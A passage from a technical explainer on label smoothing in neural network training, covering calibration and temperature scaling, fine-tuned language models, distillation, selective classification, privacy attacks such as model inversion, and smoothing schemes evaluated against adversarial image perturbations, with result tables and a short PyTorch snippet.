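2. Train with hard targets. On the validation set, record the accuracy, NLL and ECE, and the average confidence minus the accuracy. Draw a reliability diagram.
3. Fit a temperature to this network and measure again.
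4. Train with several strengths, such as 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.1, and repeat each run with different random seeds. Measure each network before and after fitting its own temperature.
5. Choose the setting with the lowest validation NLL, provided that its accuracy and its reliability diagram are acceptable.
6. Measure the chosen network once on the test set. If the inputs in use will differ from the training data, measure it on altered inputs as well.

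A reliability diagram plots the accuracy of each confidence group against its average confidence. Points on the diagonal indicate calibration, points below it overconfidence, and points above it underconfidence. Unlike the ECE, the diagram therefore shows the direction of the error.

The ECE has other weaknesses as a basis for choosing α. It depends on how predictions are grouped. Müller and colleagues used 15 groups and Guo and colleagues used 20, so their figures are best compared within each study. Useless predictions can also get a perfect ECE. On ten equally common classes, a classifier that gives every class a probability of 0.1 is right 10% of the time at a confidence of 0.1, so its ECE is 0, but its NLL is ln 10, or 2.30, which is clearly poor. Horowitz and Gal selected all their settings by validation NLL because strong smoothing can lower the ECE while making both the accuracy and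 the NLL worse. A setting chosen this way may have a higher ECE than some alternative.

Choosing α by matching the target confidence to the expected accuracy gives values that are too high. In *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2021) tried every α from 0 to 0.1 in steps of 0.01. Their CIFAR-10 network was 91.4% accurate, for which this shortcut gives α = 0.096, but 0.02 gave the best calibration on the validation set. The best value was also 0.02 for ImageNet, where the shortcut gives 0.22, and it was 0.07 for CIFAR-100, where the shortcut gives 0.21. The common default of 0.1 was not the best for any of the three datasets. The shortcut probably gives values that are too high because a network comes close to its targets on the images it trained on but is less confident on new ones.

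The comparison after temperature scaling matters most, because smoothing can look good merely by lowering confidence, which temperature scaling also does with little computation. Horowitz and Gal tuned hard-target training, label smoothing and several other methods on image, text and tabular data. Their NLL figures allow a full comparison of smoothing and hard targets in nine combinations of dataset and network. Smoothing had the lower NLL in four of the nine before temperature scaling, but in only two after it. Hard targets then had the lower NLL in all five image settings. With a large residual network on CIFAR-100, for example, the NLL before scaling was 0.839 with smoothing and 0.879 with hard targets. After scaling, it was 0.837 with smoothing and 0.807 with hard targets.

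One of the two exceptions was large. On 20 Newsgroups, a collection of forum posts on twenty topics, smoothing had an NLL of 0.636 after scaling, against 0.731 for hard targets. Horowitz and Gal were promoting their own method, which trains a network to give similar predictions to similar inputs, but they had no stake in whether smoothing or hard targets did better.

Given these results, it makes sense to fit a temperature to a hard-target network first, and to adopt smoothing if it still improves the NLL or the accuracy after temperature scaling. In 2019, smoothing had looked like a way to avoid temperature scaling. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, describes temperature scaling as a strong baseline that takes almost no extra work, but warns that a network calibrated on familiar data can remain confidently wrong on unfamiliar data.

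### Smoothing more where inputs are easy to attack

A single temperature or α treats all inputs alike, although some are far more prone to overconfidence than others. Qin and colleagues found that adversarial attacks can identify many of these overconfidence-prone inputs. For each test image, they used the Carlini-Wagner attack to find the smallest change that altered the predicted class. They then sorted the images into ten equal groups by the size of that change.

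Accuracy and confidence were both lowest for the most easily attacked images. Confidence exceeded accuracy in every group, and the gap was largest for these images. The ECE of the hardest images to attack was close to 0. This pattern held on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and generally on ImageNet, although the most easily attacked ImageNet group was fairly well calibrated. Easily attacked images lie near the boundary between two classes, where overconfident networks are less unsure than they should be.

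The finding compares inputs to one network. It doesn't imply that a better calibrated network is harder to attack.

Their algorithm, AR-AdaLS (adversarial robustness based adaptive label smoothing), gives each group its own strength. It sorts the training and validation images into ten groups by ease of attack and starts with hard targets. After each epoch, it updates the true class's target t in each group:

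new t = old t − s × (confidence − accuracy)

The confidence and accuracy come from the matching validation group, and s is a small step size. Suppose a group has a confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.70. With s = 0.005, its target drops by 0.001 in that epoch, which with ten classes raises its α by 0.0011. If the group becomes underconfident, the target rises again. The algorithm sorts images by how easy they are to attack because the network's confidence is close to 1 on nearly all training images, which makes it useless for sorting them.

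The next table compares the ECE on ordinary test images and on versions corrupted by noise, blur, weather effects and similar changes. Blank cells mean that no result was reported.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-100, corrupted | ImageNet, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard targets | 0.025 | 0.061 | 0.167 | 0.182 | 0.107 |
| Hard targets, fitted T | 0.008 | 0.043 | | 0.140 | |
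| Uniform smoothing, best α | 0.011 | 0.028 | 0.101 | 0.163 | 0.081 |
| AR-AdaLS | 0.006 | 0.023 | 0.064 | 0.132 | 0.069 |

AR-AdaLS had the lowest ECE in every column, with no significant change in accuracy. The gain comes from sorting the images. When Qin and colleagues let the same update rule learn one smoothing strength for all images, it did about as well as uniform smoothing with a swept α. On CIFAR-100, uniform smoothing gave better calibration than temperature scaling on ordinary images but worse on corrupted ones, so a ranking from clean test data may not hold when the inputs change.

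The algorithm takes a lot of compute because it has to attack every training and validation image. The attacks can run once, on an ordinary network trained beforehand, or repeatedly during training. The 0.132 on corrupted CIFAR-100 required repeated attacks. A single round gave 0.142, slightly worse than a fitted temperature.

Ensembling, or averaging the predictions of several networks, is competitive with all of these methods under corruption. An ensemble of five hard-target networks had an ECE of 0.065 on corrupted CIFAR-10 and 0.042 on corrupted ImageNet. But averaging itself lowers confidence, so an ensemble of well-calibrated networks tends to be underconfident. Qin and colleagues avoided this by adjusting the targets according to the calibration of the whole ensemble, which reduced the two ECEs to 0.044 and 0.040. Anyone who trains an ensemble with label smoothing should choose α using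 the ensemble's reliability diagram rather than each member's.

A later paper, *FedLAS* (Bahavan, Seneviratne and Halgamuge, 2026), adjusts the smoothing of each example according to the norm of its features, a signal that takes less computation than an attack. The method also detects underconfidence, which ordinary smoothing can only make worse. *FedLAS* reports a lower ECE than modern baselines at the same accuracy.

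### Fine-tuned language models

A language model is a classifier whose classes are the tokens of its vocabulary. Fine-tuning it to follow instructions tends to make it overconfident, as Huang and colleagues showed for several open models. They fine-tuned three models on each of three instruction datasets, once with hard targets and once with label smoothing at α = 0.1, and measured calibration on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Each cell shows the ECE with hard targets first, then with smoothing.

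| Fine-tuning data | Mistral 7B | LLaMA 3 8B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.134 → 0.094 | 0.113 → 0.073 | 0.343 → 0.125 |
| Tulu 3 | 0.096 → 0.028 | 0.050 → 0.012 | 0.341 → 0.020 |
| OpenHermes | 0.071 → 0.014 | 0.038 → 0.016 | 0.353 → 0.016 |

Smoothing lowered the ECE in all nine cases and changed the accuracy by at most about one percentage point. This result is stronger than smoothing's results on images, but the comparison is with no correction, so a fitted temperature might have done as well.

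Huang and colleagues derived a limit on confidence to explain why label smoothing helps small LLaMA 3 models less. A model computes its logits from D final features. If the features and the output weights have bounded size, the largest possible gap between logits grows only with the square root of D. The maximum confidence for a given gap falls as the vocabulary grows. If the largest possible gap is 10, confidence can reach 0.9996 with ten classes but only 0.18 with 100,000 tokens.

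Gemma 2 doesn't fit this account well. It has only 2,304 final features and a vocabulary of 256,000, yet it had by far the highest ECE of the three models before smoothing, and smoothing removed most of that error. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the soft cap that Gemma 2 applies to its logits. Their explanation is hard to accept as it stands, because a soft cap compresses large logits and can't by itself widen the gaps between them. Model size and vocabulary size are therefore weak guides to whether smoothing will help, and a reliability diagram of the fine-tuned model is a better one.

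Computing the smoothed loss also takes a lot of memory when the vocabulary is large. With a hard target, the loss depends only on the true token's logit and a sum of exponentials, and efficient implementations avoid storing all the other tokens' logits. Smoothing adds the average of all the logits to the loss, which many of those implementations don't support. For a batch of 8,192 tokens with Gemma 2's vocabulary, PyTorch's compiled loss needed 8,000 MB with hard targets and 16,000 MB with smoothing. Huang and colleagues wrote a routine that adds up the logits block by block and needs 1,164 MB in either case. With smoothing, it takes 73 milliseconds per batch, compared with 62 for PyTorch's.

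## Side effects to check before adopting it

Label smoothing gives every wrong class the same target probability, even though a bird in flight looks more like an airplane than a truck. A network that matches this target for a picture of a bird gives airplane and truck the same logit, so you can no longer tell from its output which wrong class the picture resembles. Several side effects come from this missing information, or from the tight feature clusters that accompany it.

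### What the output loses

Hard targets also give both wrong classes the same value, 0, but training enforces this equality only weakly. If the airplane logit is 8 below the bird logit and the truck logit is 12 below, both classes have probabilities under 0.001. The gradient on either logit is then tiny, so the difference of 4 between them persists. With smoothing, the gradient pulls both logits towards the same point, 4.51 below the bird logit.

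Müller and colleagues used 600 images of airplanes and dogs to estimate how much information about individual training images remains in the difference between two logits. If the difference identified every image, the information would be ln 600, or 6.4. Late in training with smoothing, the estimate was slightly above ln 2, or 0.69, which is enough to tell airplanes from dogs and almost nothing else.

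*Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck* (Kudo, 2025) proves that label smoothing leads to an information bottleneck, which is an output that keeps as much information as possible about the label for a given amount of information about the input. If X is the input, Y the label and T a class drawn from the network's output probabilities, the mutual information I(X;T) measures how much T reveals about the input, and I(T;Y) measures how much it reveals about the label. The proof assumes that identical inputs never have different labels and that the network can produce any probabilities on the training set.

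Cross-entropy is lowest only when the output equals the target, and the smoothed target depends only on the label. At the minimum, T therefore reveals nothing about the input beyond its label:

I(X;T) = I(T;Y)

As α rises from 0 to 1, this shared value falls from the full entropy of the labels to zero. With ten equally common classes, it is 3.32 bits at α = 0, 2.60 at α = 0.1 and 0.90 at α = 0.5.

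The equation also holds for hard targets, so an ideal hard-target network would lose the same resemblances. In practice, a network trained on hard targets keeps some of them, because training can reach the minimum of the smoothed loss but not that of the hard-target loss.

Losing information can be useful when that information is irrelevant to the label. When Kudo covered parts of CIFAR-10 images with random handwritten digits, smoothing removed much of the information about the digits from the network's last-layer features, but it did not significantly improve accuracy on the CIFAR-10 labels. Uniform smoothing is no longer optimal when people disagree about an image's label. On CIFAR-10H, which records several people's labels for each image, Kudo found outputs that kept more information about the label than uniform smoothing did, for the same amount of information about the input.

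Label smoothing can reduce how much the wrong-class logits vary among training images of the same class. You can check for this by comparing models trained with and without smoothing. The reduction matters only if something downstream uses that variation.

### Distillation and transfer

Knowledge distillation trains a student network, usually a small one, to match the output probabilities of a larger teacher. The student learns which classes resemble each other from the probabilities the teacher gives to wrong classes. A temperature above 1 makes these small probabilities larger and easier to learn from.

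Müller and colleagues found that a teacher network trained with label smoothing can be more accurate but produce a less accurate student. On handwritten digits, a teacher trained with hard targets and dropout had an error of 0.67%, and its student had 0.74%. A teacher trained with smoothing instead of dropout had an error of 0.59%, but its student had 0.91%. On CIFAR-10, students of smoothed teachers did no better than students trained directly with label smoothing, and sometimes did worse.

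Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation*, disputed the general conclusion, arguing that smoothing also moves similar classes further apart, which makes them easier for the student to separate. Chandrasegaran, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility*, traced much of the disagreement to temperature. The table shows their students' accuracy in percent, with a hard-target teacher first and a smoothed teacher (α = 0.1) second. CUB contains photographs of 200 bird species.

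| Data and student | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 | Temperature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 71.5 / 71.6 | 71.3 / 68.4 | 69.6 / 66.6 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 76.5 / 77.0 | 76.2 / 76.1 | 75.4 / 75.8 |
| CUB, ResNet-18 | 80.2 / 80.9 | 80.8 / 80.4 | 80.8 / 78.2 |
| CUB, MobileNetV2 | 81.1 / 81.7 | 81.9 / 80.6 | 81.3 / 79.0 |

At temperature 1, the smoothed teacher produced the better student in every comparison. At higher temperatures, its students got worse, and the two ResNet-18 students and the MobileNetV2 student fell behind the same models trained by the hard-target teacher. Chandrasegaran and colleagues explain that a higher temperature raises the probabilities of the most similar wrong classes, which pulls the student's features for those classes together and cancels the extra separation.

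The small logit gaps of a smoothed teacher may contribute too. With 1,000 classes and α = 0.1, the optimal gap is 9.11. Dividing it by 3 cuts the true class's probability from 0.90 to 0.02, which leaves the student with nearly uniform targets.

Temperature could explain the result on handwritten digits, where Müller and colleagues used a loss equivalent to a high temperature. It doesn't fully explain their CIFAR-10 result, because they distilled the smoothed teachers at temperature 1. Anyone planning to distil a smoothed network should therefore start at temperature 1 and measure the student's accuracy rather than the teacher's. They should compare that student with students distilled from a hard-target teacher at several temperatures, and with one trained with label smoothing and no teacher.

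Label smoothing can also hurt transfer learning, which reuses a network's features for a new task. In *MaxSup*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, froze their features and fitted linear classifiers to other datasets. Smoothing improved accuracy on ImageNet but reduced it from 75.4% to 71.3% on CIFAR-100, from 70.2% to 64.5% on CUB and from 91.0% to 84.8% on flowers. Accuracy on pets fell by only 0.3 points.

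The drop in accuracy also depends on tuning. On CIFAR-10, smoothing lowered accuracy by 6.8 points in one test but by 1.6 points after a wider search for the linear classifier's regularization strength. When Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a whole network for image segmentation instead of freezing it, pretraining with smoothing helped slightly. The relevant measurement is accuracy on the new task after the same kind of fine-tuning the final system will use.

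### Abstaining on low confidence

A rule that sends low-confidence cases to a human reviewer works only if wrong predictions have lower confidence than right ones. Good calibration doesn't guarantee this, since a classifier with the same confidence in every case can still have an ECE of 0.

Researchers call this use of confidence selective classification. Coverage is the share of predictions that the system accepts, and risk is the error rate among them. In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) trained ImageNet classifiers and a network that labels the pixels of street scenes, changing only α between runs. Smoothing slightly reduced risk when the system accepted every prediction, but increased it when the system accepted only the more confident ones. When they limited risk to 1% on ImageNet, every smoothed network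 had coverage close to zero.

They also tested the ImageNet networks on a mixture of 40,000 ordinary photographs and 50,889 sketches of the same classes. Each network accepted the 10% of images (9,088) on which it was most confident, and the table gives the error rate among those, calculated from the reported counts. ViT-S-16 is a vision transformer, a different kind of network from ResNet-50.

| α | ResNet-50 | ViT-S-16 |
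|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| 0.1 | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| 0.2 | 8.5% | 3.9% |
| 0.3 | 10.0% | 6.0% |

For ResNet-50, accepted errors on sketches rose from 74 with hard targets to 296 at α = 0.1. Accepted errors on photographs rose too, from 94 to 174, so unfamiliar images make the problem worse but don't cause all of it.

Xia and colleagues explain the effect by comparing gradients. Let r be the probability that the predicted class is correct. Relative to hard targets, smoothing adds a downward push on that class's logit of

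α(r − 1/K)

With 1,000 classes and α = 0.1, the push is 0.095 for a prediction with a 95% chance of being right and 0.050 for one with a 50% chance. If both predictions start with equal confidence, the more reliable one loses more confidence. The analysis concerns training gradients, but the networks behaved consistently with it on new images. At the same confidence, wrong predictions had higher top logits than right ones in the smoothed ResNet-50, while their top logits were similar in the hard-target network.

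This difference suggests a correction that needs no retraining. The user subtracts the mean logit from all the logits, giving values v, and scores each prediction by

max v_k / (Σ |v_k|^p)^(1/p)

The exponent p comes from a search on validation data. For a given softmax confidence, a higher top logit generally lowers this score, so wrong predictions move down the ranking. The correction brought the smoothed networks close to the hard-target ones and had little effect on the hard-target networks. The score is not a probability, so a system that needs probabilities still has to get them from softmax.

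The right measurement is a risk-coverage curve, which plots the error rate among accepted predictions as the confidence threshold changes. The relevant point on the curve is the error rate the application can tolerate. The area under the curve is a common summary, but it can hide a failure at high confidence thresholds.

### Misclassified training examples

The smoothing penalty also behaves differently when the network is wrong. The linear penalty on the logit gaps can be written as

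α(z_t − z̄)

where z_t is the true class's logit and z̄ is the mean of all the logits. On a correctly classified example, this penalty restrains the winning logit. On a misclassified one, it pushes down the true class, which is already losing. Zhou and colleagues call the part of the penalty that involves classes above the true one "error amplification".

A small example suggests that the name is too strong. Suppose a network gives the true class a logit of 2 and the two wrong classes logits of 4 and 0. If each logit moves by the negative of its gradient, the higher wrong class's lead over the true class shrinks by 1.75 with hard targets and by 1.65 with smoothing at α = 0.1. The network still corrects its mistake, but about 6% more slowly.

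Zhou and colleagues propose an alternative, MaxSup, which replaces z_t in the penalty with the largest logit. It is identical to label smoothing when the prediction is correct. On a wrong prediction, it lowers the logit of the predicted class, which reduces that class's lead by 1.85 in the example. The next table shows their ImageNet accuracies in percent.

| Network | Hard targets | Label smoothing | MaxSup |
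|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.1 | 69.5 | 70.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.4 | 76.9 | 77.7 |
| ResNet-101 | 76.0 | 77.4 | 78.2 |
| MobileNetV2 | 71.4 | 71.6 | 72.1 |
| DeiT-Small | 74.4 | 76.1 | 76.5 |

MaxSup beat label smoothing by 0.4 to 0.8 points, with a standard deviation between runs of at most 0.17 for either method. It also kept more variation within each class and recovered part of the accuracy lost in transfer, reaching 73.9% on CIFAR-100.

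The evidence that error amplification causes the difference is weaker. In a separate test on DeiT-Small, removing the error-amplification part of the penalty raised accuracy only from 75.91% to 75.98%. Training with that part alone lowered accuracy from 74.21% to 73.63%, but this version averaged over the few classes scored above the true one instead of dividing by all 1,000, which made it far stronger than the same term in ordinary label smoothing.

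Average confidence, measured separately on right and wrong validation predictions, can show whether the effect matters for a particular network. The effect should be smallest on datasets where the network soon classifies nearly every training example correctly. MaxSup's gains in accuracy don't show that its confidence is a better guide to when the model should abstain. Testing that requires a separate risk-coverage curve.

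### Privacy

*Be Careful What You Smooth For* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2023) found that ordinary label smoothing makes model inversion attacks more successful, while negative smoothing makes them less so. These attacks use a trained classifier to generate images with the characteristic features of a class. In a face-recognition network, each class is a person, so the images can reveal private information.

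Negative smoothing uses an α below zero. With ten classes and α = −0.05, the target is 1.045 for the true class and −0.005 for each other class, so training penalizes probability on wrong classes even more than it would with hard targets.

They trained ResNet-152 networks on two sets of celebrity photographs, FaceScrub (530 people) and CelebA (1,000 people). Attack accuracy is the share of generated images that a separate classifier assigns to the intended person. Feature distance measures how far the generated faces are from the nearest training photographs, so a lower value means a closer resemblance.

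| Data | α | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy | Feature distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub | 0 | 94.9% | 94.3% | 0.71 |
| | 0.1 | 97.4% | 95.2% | 0.63 |
| | −0.05 | 91.5% | 14.3% | 1.23 |
| CelebA | 0 | 87.1% | 81.8% | 0.74 |
| | 0.1 | 95.1% | 92.9% | 0.61 |
| | −0.05 | 83.6% | 26.4% | 1.04 |

Negative smoothing lowered test accuracy by about 3.5 points compared with hard targets. Compared with ordinary smoothing, the drop was 5.9 points on FaceScrub and 11.5 on CelebA. Negative smoothing also made calibration worse, so it is a poor choice where the predicted probabilities matter.

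Ordinary smoothing increased leakage most when there were few training photographs per person. Some of the increase may reflect better recognition, since test accuracy on CelebA also rose by eight points. It is uncertain whether negative smoothing protects against new attacks, because Struppek and colleagues ran existing attacks with their default settings and leave open whether an attacker could adapt to the defence. If the classes are people, an evaluation should report attack accuracy and feature distance alongside test accuracy, and include attacks designed for the defence.

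Privacy can also fail during training. In federated learning, users keep their data on their devices and send only gradients to a central server. Sami, Sen and Güler (2026) showed in *MineGrad* that a malicious server can recover users' text from the gradients they send while fine-tuning a language model. For three of the four models tested, the attack recovered short texts almost perfectly.

Label smoothing should give little protection against an attack that recovers text from shared gradients. In the equations of Sami and colleagues, the label affects the relevant gradient only through a multiplier, the network's probability for one class minus that class's target. With four classes and α = 0.1, smoothing typically changes the multiplier from 1 to 0.975, so the gradient shrinks by 2.5% but still contains the text. Any claim that smoothing protects shared gradients therefore needs a test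 of how much text an attacker can recover with and without it.

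## Choosing which classes receive the removed probability: the schemes compared under attack

Ordinary label smoothing makes q′ uniform in the formula q = (1 − α)y + αq′, but q′ can be any distribution over the classes. Goibert and Dohmatob compared four choices of q′, or smoothing schemes, as defences against adversarial examples, three of which they designed for this purpose.

### One penalty for every scheme

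Goibert and Dohmatob first limit how far a training label may move from the hard target. They measure this by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two lists of probabilities. Moving 0.1 from the true class to other classes makes the absolute differences sum to 0.2, so the distance is 0.1. The labels within distance α of the hard target are therefore those that keep at least 1 − α on the true class. The formula above produces all of them as q′ varies.

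Their Theorem 1 turns the choice of q′ into a penalty on the logits z. Softmax gives ln p_k = z_k − A, where A is the logarithm of the sum of all the exponentials. Since the target's probabilities add up to 1, the cross-entropy simplifies:

−Σ q_k ln p_k = A − qᵀz

Here qᵀz is the average of the logits, weighted by q. For a hard target, the same formula gives A − yᵀz. The smoothed loss exceeds the hard-target loss by (y − q)ᵀz, and y − q equals α(y − q′), so

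smoothed loss = hard-target cross-entropy + α(y − q′)ᵀz

The penalty is α times the gap between the true class's logit and the q′-weighted average of the logits, so the scheme determines which gap the penalty applies to.

The paper's summary table reverses the sign that the theorem gives the penalty in the three new schemes. Implementations should use the theorem's sign, because with the reversed sign training would reward wide gaps. Zhou and colleagues derived the penalty for uniform q′ in their own work and got the same sign as the theorem.

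### The four schemes

- **Standard** smoothing spreads q′ evenly over the wrong classes. The penalty is the average gap.
- **Adversarial** smoothing puts all of q′ on the class with the lowest logit. The penalty is the largest gap.
- **Boltzmann** smoothing gives each wrong class a weight proportional to exp(−z_k/T), so lower logits get more. The temperature T sets how uneven the weights are. As T approaches 0 the scheme becomes adversarial smoothing, and as T grows it becomes standard smoothing.
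- **Second-best** smoothing puts all of q′ on the wrong class with the highest logit. The penalty is the smallest gap.

In all four schemes, the true class's target is exactly 1 − α, unless the true class has the lowest logit under adversarial smoothing. With ten classes, an α of 0.1 here is equivalent to an α of 0.111 in ordinary smoothing, which spreads the removed probability over all the classes, including the true one.

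Adversarial smoothing is so named because it picks the worst-case label, the one within distance α of the hard target that gives the network the highest loss. Goibert and Dohmatob call it the label version of adversarial training, which maximizes the loss over changes to the input. The exact maximum over labels is easy to find because it only requires locating the lowest logit. But the scheme doesn't alter the images, so it doesn't directly train the network on the inputs an attacker would use.

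Second-best smoothing is motivated by the fact that an attacker only has to raise one wrong class above the true one, and the closest is usually the easiest. Yet its penalty narrows the gap to that class. Goibert and Dohmatob note that the penalty resembles a sign-reversed hinge loss, the loss that support vector machines use to widen this gap.

If a four-class network produces the logits (5, 2, 0, −1) and the first class is the true one, the hard-target loss is 0.057. The table shows how much each scheme adds to this loss.

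| Scheme | q′ on the three wrong classes | Penalty before multiplying by α | Total loss at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 5 − 0.33 = 4.67 | 0.524 |
| Adversarial | 0, 0, 1 | 5 − (−1) = 6 | 0.657 |
| Boltzmann, T = 1 | 0.035, 0.259, 0.705 | 5 − (−0.64) = 5.64 | 0.621 |
| Second-best | 1, 0, 0 | 5 − 2 = 3 | 0.357 |

At T = 10, the Boltzmann penalty drops to 4.82, close to the standard one. Goibert and Dohmatob found that the temperature made little difference and suggest 0.001 as a default. At that temperature, a class whose logit is 0.01 lower than another's gets about 22,000 times the weight, so the scheme is practically the same as adversarial smoothing.

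None of the schemes adds noticeable training time, because the network computes the logits anyway. In PyTorch, adversarial smoothing takes a few lines:

```python
worst = logits.detach().argmin(dim=1)
target = (1 - a) * F.one_hot(labels, K) + a * F.one_hot(worst, K)
loss = F.cross_entropy(logits, target)
```

With two classes, all four schemes give the same target to every correctly classified example, because the only wrong class is both the strongest and the weakest.

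### The best output under each scheme

Goibert and Dohmatob do not work out which logits minimize each loss, but the penalties make this a short calculation.

The best output under standard smoothing is again the target itself, here 1 − α on the true class and α/(K − 1) on each wrong class, so the optimal gap becomes

m = ln((1 − α)(K − 1)/α)

which is 3.30 for four classes and 4.39 for ten, at α = 0.1.

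Adversarial smoothing has the same best output as standard smoothing. Its penalty is the largest gap, which is never smaller than the average gap, so its loss is never below the standard loss. The two losses are equal when all the gaps are equal and positive, as they are at the standard minimum when α is below (K − 1)/K. The Boltzmann penalty lies between the average and the largest gap, so the same argument applies to it.

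These three schemes therefore differ only in how they treat outputs that have not reached the minimum. In the four-class example with α = 0.1, standard smoothing raises the two lowest logits about equally (gradients of −0.027 and −0.031), while adversarial smoothing raises only the lowest (gradient of −0.098). A network that fits its training data closely should produce nearly the same outputs under either scheme.

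No finite logits minimize the loss under second-best smoothing. Its target is 1 − α for the true class, α for the strongest wrong class and 0 for all the others, so training keeps lowering the logits of those other classes, just as it does with hard targets. In a four-class problem with α = 0.1, the best gap between the true-class logit and that of the strongest wrong class approaches ln 9, or 2.20. If that gap stays at 2.20 while the gaps to the other two classes widen from 5 to 10, the loss falls from 0.337 to 0.3252, approaching its lower limit of 0.3251. Because the scheme limits only one gap per example, it does not stop the growth of logits that label smoothing is supposed to prevent.

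The schemes also differ on misclassified examples. In the earlier example with a true-class logit of 2 and wrong-class logits of 4 and 0, one gradient step at α = 0.1 reduces the higher wrong class's lead over the true class by 1.75 with hard targets, 1.65 with adversarial smoothing, 1.60 with standard smoothing and 1.55 with second-best smoothing. Second-best smoothing corrects the mistake most slowly because it gives the removed probability to the wrong class that already has the highest logit.

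A scheme can also take into account how similar the classes are. In *Delving Deep into Label Smoothing*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2020) argued that the label for a cat image should give more probability to dog than to automobile. For each class, their online label smoothing averages the network's predictions on the training images it classified correctly in the previous epoch, and uses that average as q′. In the first epoch, q′ is uniform. The method raised the ImageNet accuracy of a ResNet-50 by 1.4 points.

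Online label smoothing does not set a finite gap either. If the network matched the target on every image of a class, the average prediction c would satisfy c = (1 − α)y + αc, whose only solution is c = y. The targets therefore move closer to one-hot labels as the network fits them better. On real data, images that remain ambiguous slow this down. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) proposes varying α instead of q′ in adversarial training, smoothing each example in proportion to its difficulty.

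### A Gaussian example and its limits

To explain how smoothing could make a classifier more robust, Goibert and Dohmatob used a problem simple enough to solve by hand. The label Y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Given Y, the d features are independent Gaussians, and feature j has mean Yμ_j and standard deviation σ_j. A linear classifier predicts the sign of wᵀx.

An attacker who can change every feature by ε moves each one against the sign of its weight. This lowers the true class's score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The accuracy under attack is

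Ψ((wᵀμ − ε Σ|w_j|) / √(Σ w_j² σ_j²))

where Ψ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. Without an attack, the best classifier is the Bayes classifier, with weights μ_j/σ_j². With an attack, the best weights are sign(μ_j) · max(|μ_j| − ε, 0)/σ_j². The most robust classifier thus ignores every feature whose mean is smaller than the budget, because an attacker can reverse what that feature indicates.

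In their version, σ_j falls in equal steps from 1 and μ_j = σ_j², so the Bayes weights are all 1. With two features, the means are 1 and 0.25 and the standard deviations are 1 and 0.5. The formula gives these accuracies:

| Weights | No attack | ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the Bayes classifier | 86.8% | 74.9% |
| (4, 1) | 85.4% | 77.2% |
| (1, 0), the most robust for this budget | 84.1% | 77.3% |

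Giving more weight to the first feature slightly lowers ordinary accuracy but raises accuracy under attack by more. Adversarial smoothing had this effect in Goibert and Dohmatob's experiments with 10 and 100 features. Their smoothed classifiers were more accurate than the Bayes classifier under attack, especially at small α, and nearly as accurate without an attack.

It is hard to see how smoothing itself could have caused the improvement. With two classes, the loss depends only on the gap m = Y·wᵀx:

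ln(1 + e^(−m)) + α · max(m, 0)

This loss is convex and the inputs are Gaussian, so the theorem of Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi applies. The best weights w point along Fisher's discriminant, which is the Bayes direction here, and α changes only their length. Neither accuracy depends on that length, so exact training would make the smoothed classifier just as robust as the Bayes classifier.

The reported improvement must then come from how Goibert and Dohmatob fitted the weights, for example by using a limited sample or stopping early. Gradient descent from zero weights first moves in the direction of μ, which is (4, 1) in the two-feature case, so stopping early would also help with hard targets in this problem.

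They also argue that smoothing penalizes badly misclassified points more heavily, which forces the decision boundary into regions with little data. The theorem implies the opposite for standard smoothing, because the penalty is negative and reduces the loss when the true class's logit is below the average of the others.

### The comparison on images

The main experiments used three ten-class image datasets: CIFAR-10, MNIST (handwritten digits) and SVHN (photographed house numbers). Goibert and Dohmatob trained a linear classifier on MNIST, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and LeNet, a small convolutional network, on all three. They tested α = 0.005, 0.1 and 0.4, and attacked each model with FGSM, BIM, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner.

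They also trained comparison models, some with hard targets and others with adversarial training using three PGD steps per update. Perturbations during training were limited to 0.25 on MNIST and 0.05 elsewhere, on pixels scaled from 0 to 1. Even with so few steps, adversarial training took 3 to 15 times as long as adversarial smoothing, so they did not run it on the ResNet-18.

The next table shows robust accuracy in percent at ε = 0.05, or about 13/255. Cells with three numbers give the results for α = 0.005, 0.1 and 0.4, in that order.

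| Attack and model | Hard targets | Standard | Adversarial | Boltzmann | Second-best | PGD-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, MNIST linear | 79.1 | 81.8 / 84.8 / 84.0 | 83.2 / 87.0 / 85.7 | 82.1 / 86.8 / 85.8 | 76.3 / 80.4 / 63.9 | 97.0 |
| FGSM, MNIST LeNet | 95.6 | 95.6 / 95.6 / 95.4 | 95.7 / 95.9 / 95.4 | 95.6 / 95.8 / 95.4 | 95.5 / 95.6 / 92.9 | 97.5 |
| FGSM, CIFAR-10 LeNet | 4.9 | 11.9 / 15.3 / 12.7 | 9.8 / 16.0 / 0.2 | 8.5 / 16.0 / 12.2 | 10.3 / 14.3 / 13.6 | 20.1 |
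| FGSM, CIFAR-10 ResNet | 9.0 | 25.4 / 34.5 / 38.9 | 24.5 / 36.5 / 43.3 | 25.2 / 34.6 / 45.0 | 19.1 / 15.9 / 23.1 | |
| FGSM, SVHN LeNet | 19.5 | 40.4 / 47.2 / 39.5 | 45.0 / 45.8 / 49.7 | 43.0 / 44.2 / 32.7 | 44.9 / 37.5 / 27.7 | 47.5 |
| BIM, MNIST linear | 77.6 | 80.1 / 82.9 / 82.6 | 81.6 / 85.4 / 84.5 | 80.3 / 85.3 / 84.1 | 73.6 / 77.2 / 59.7 | 97.0 |
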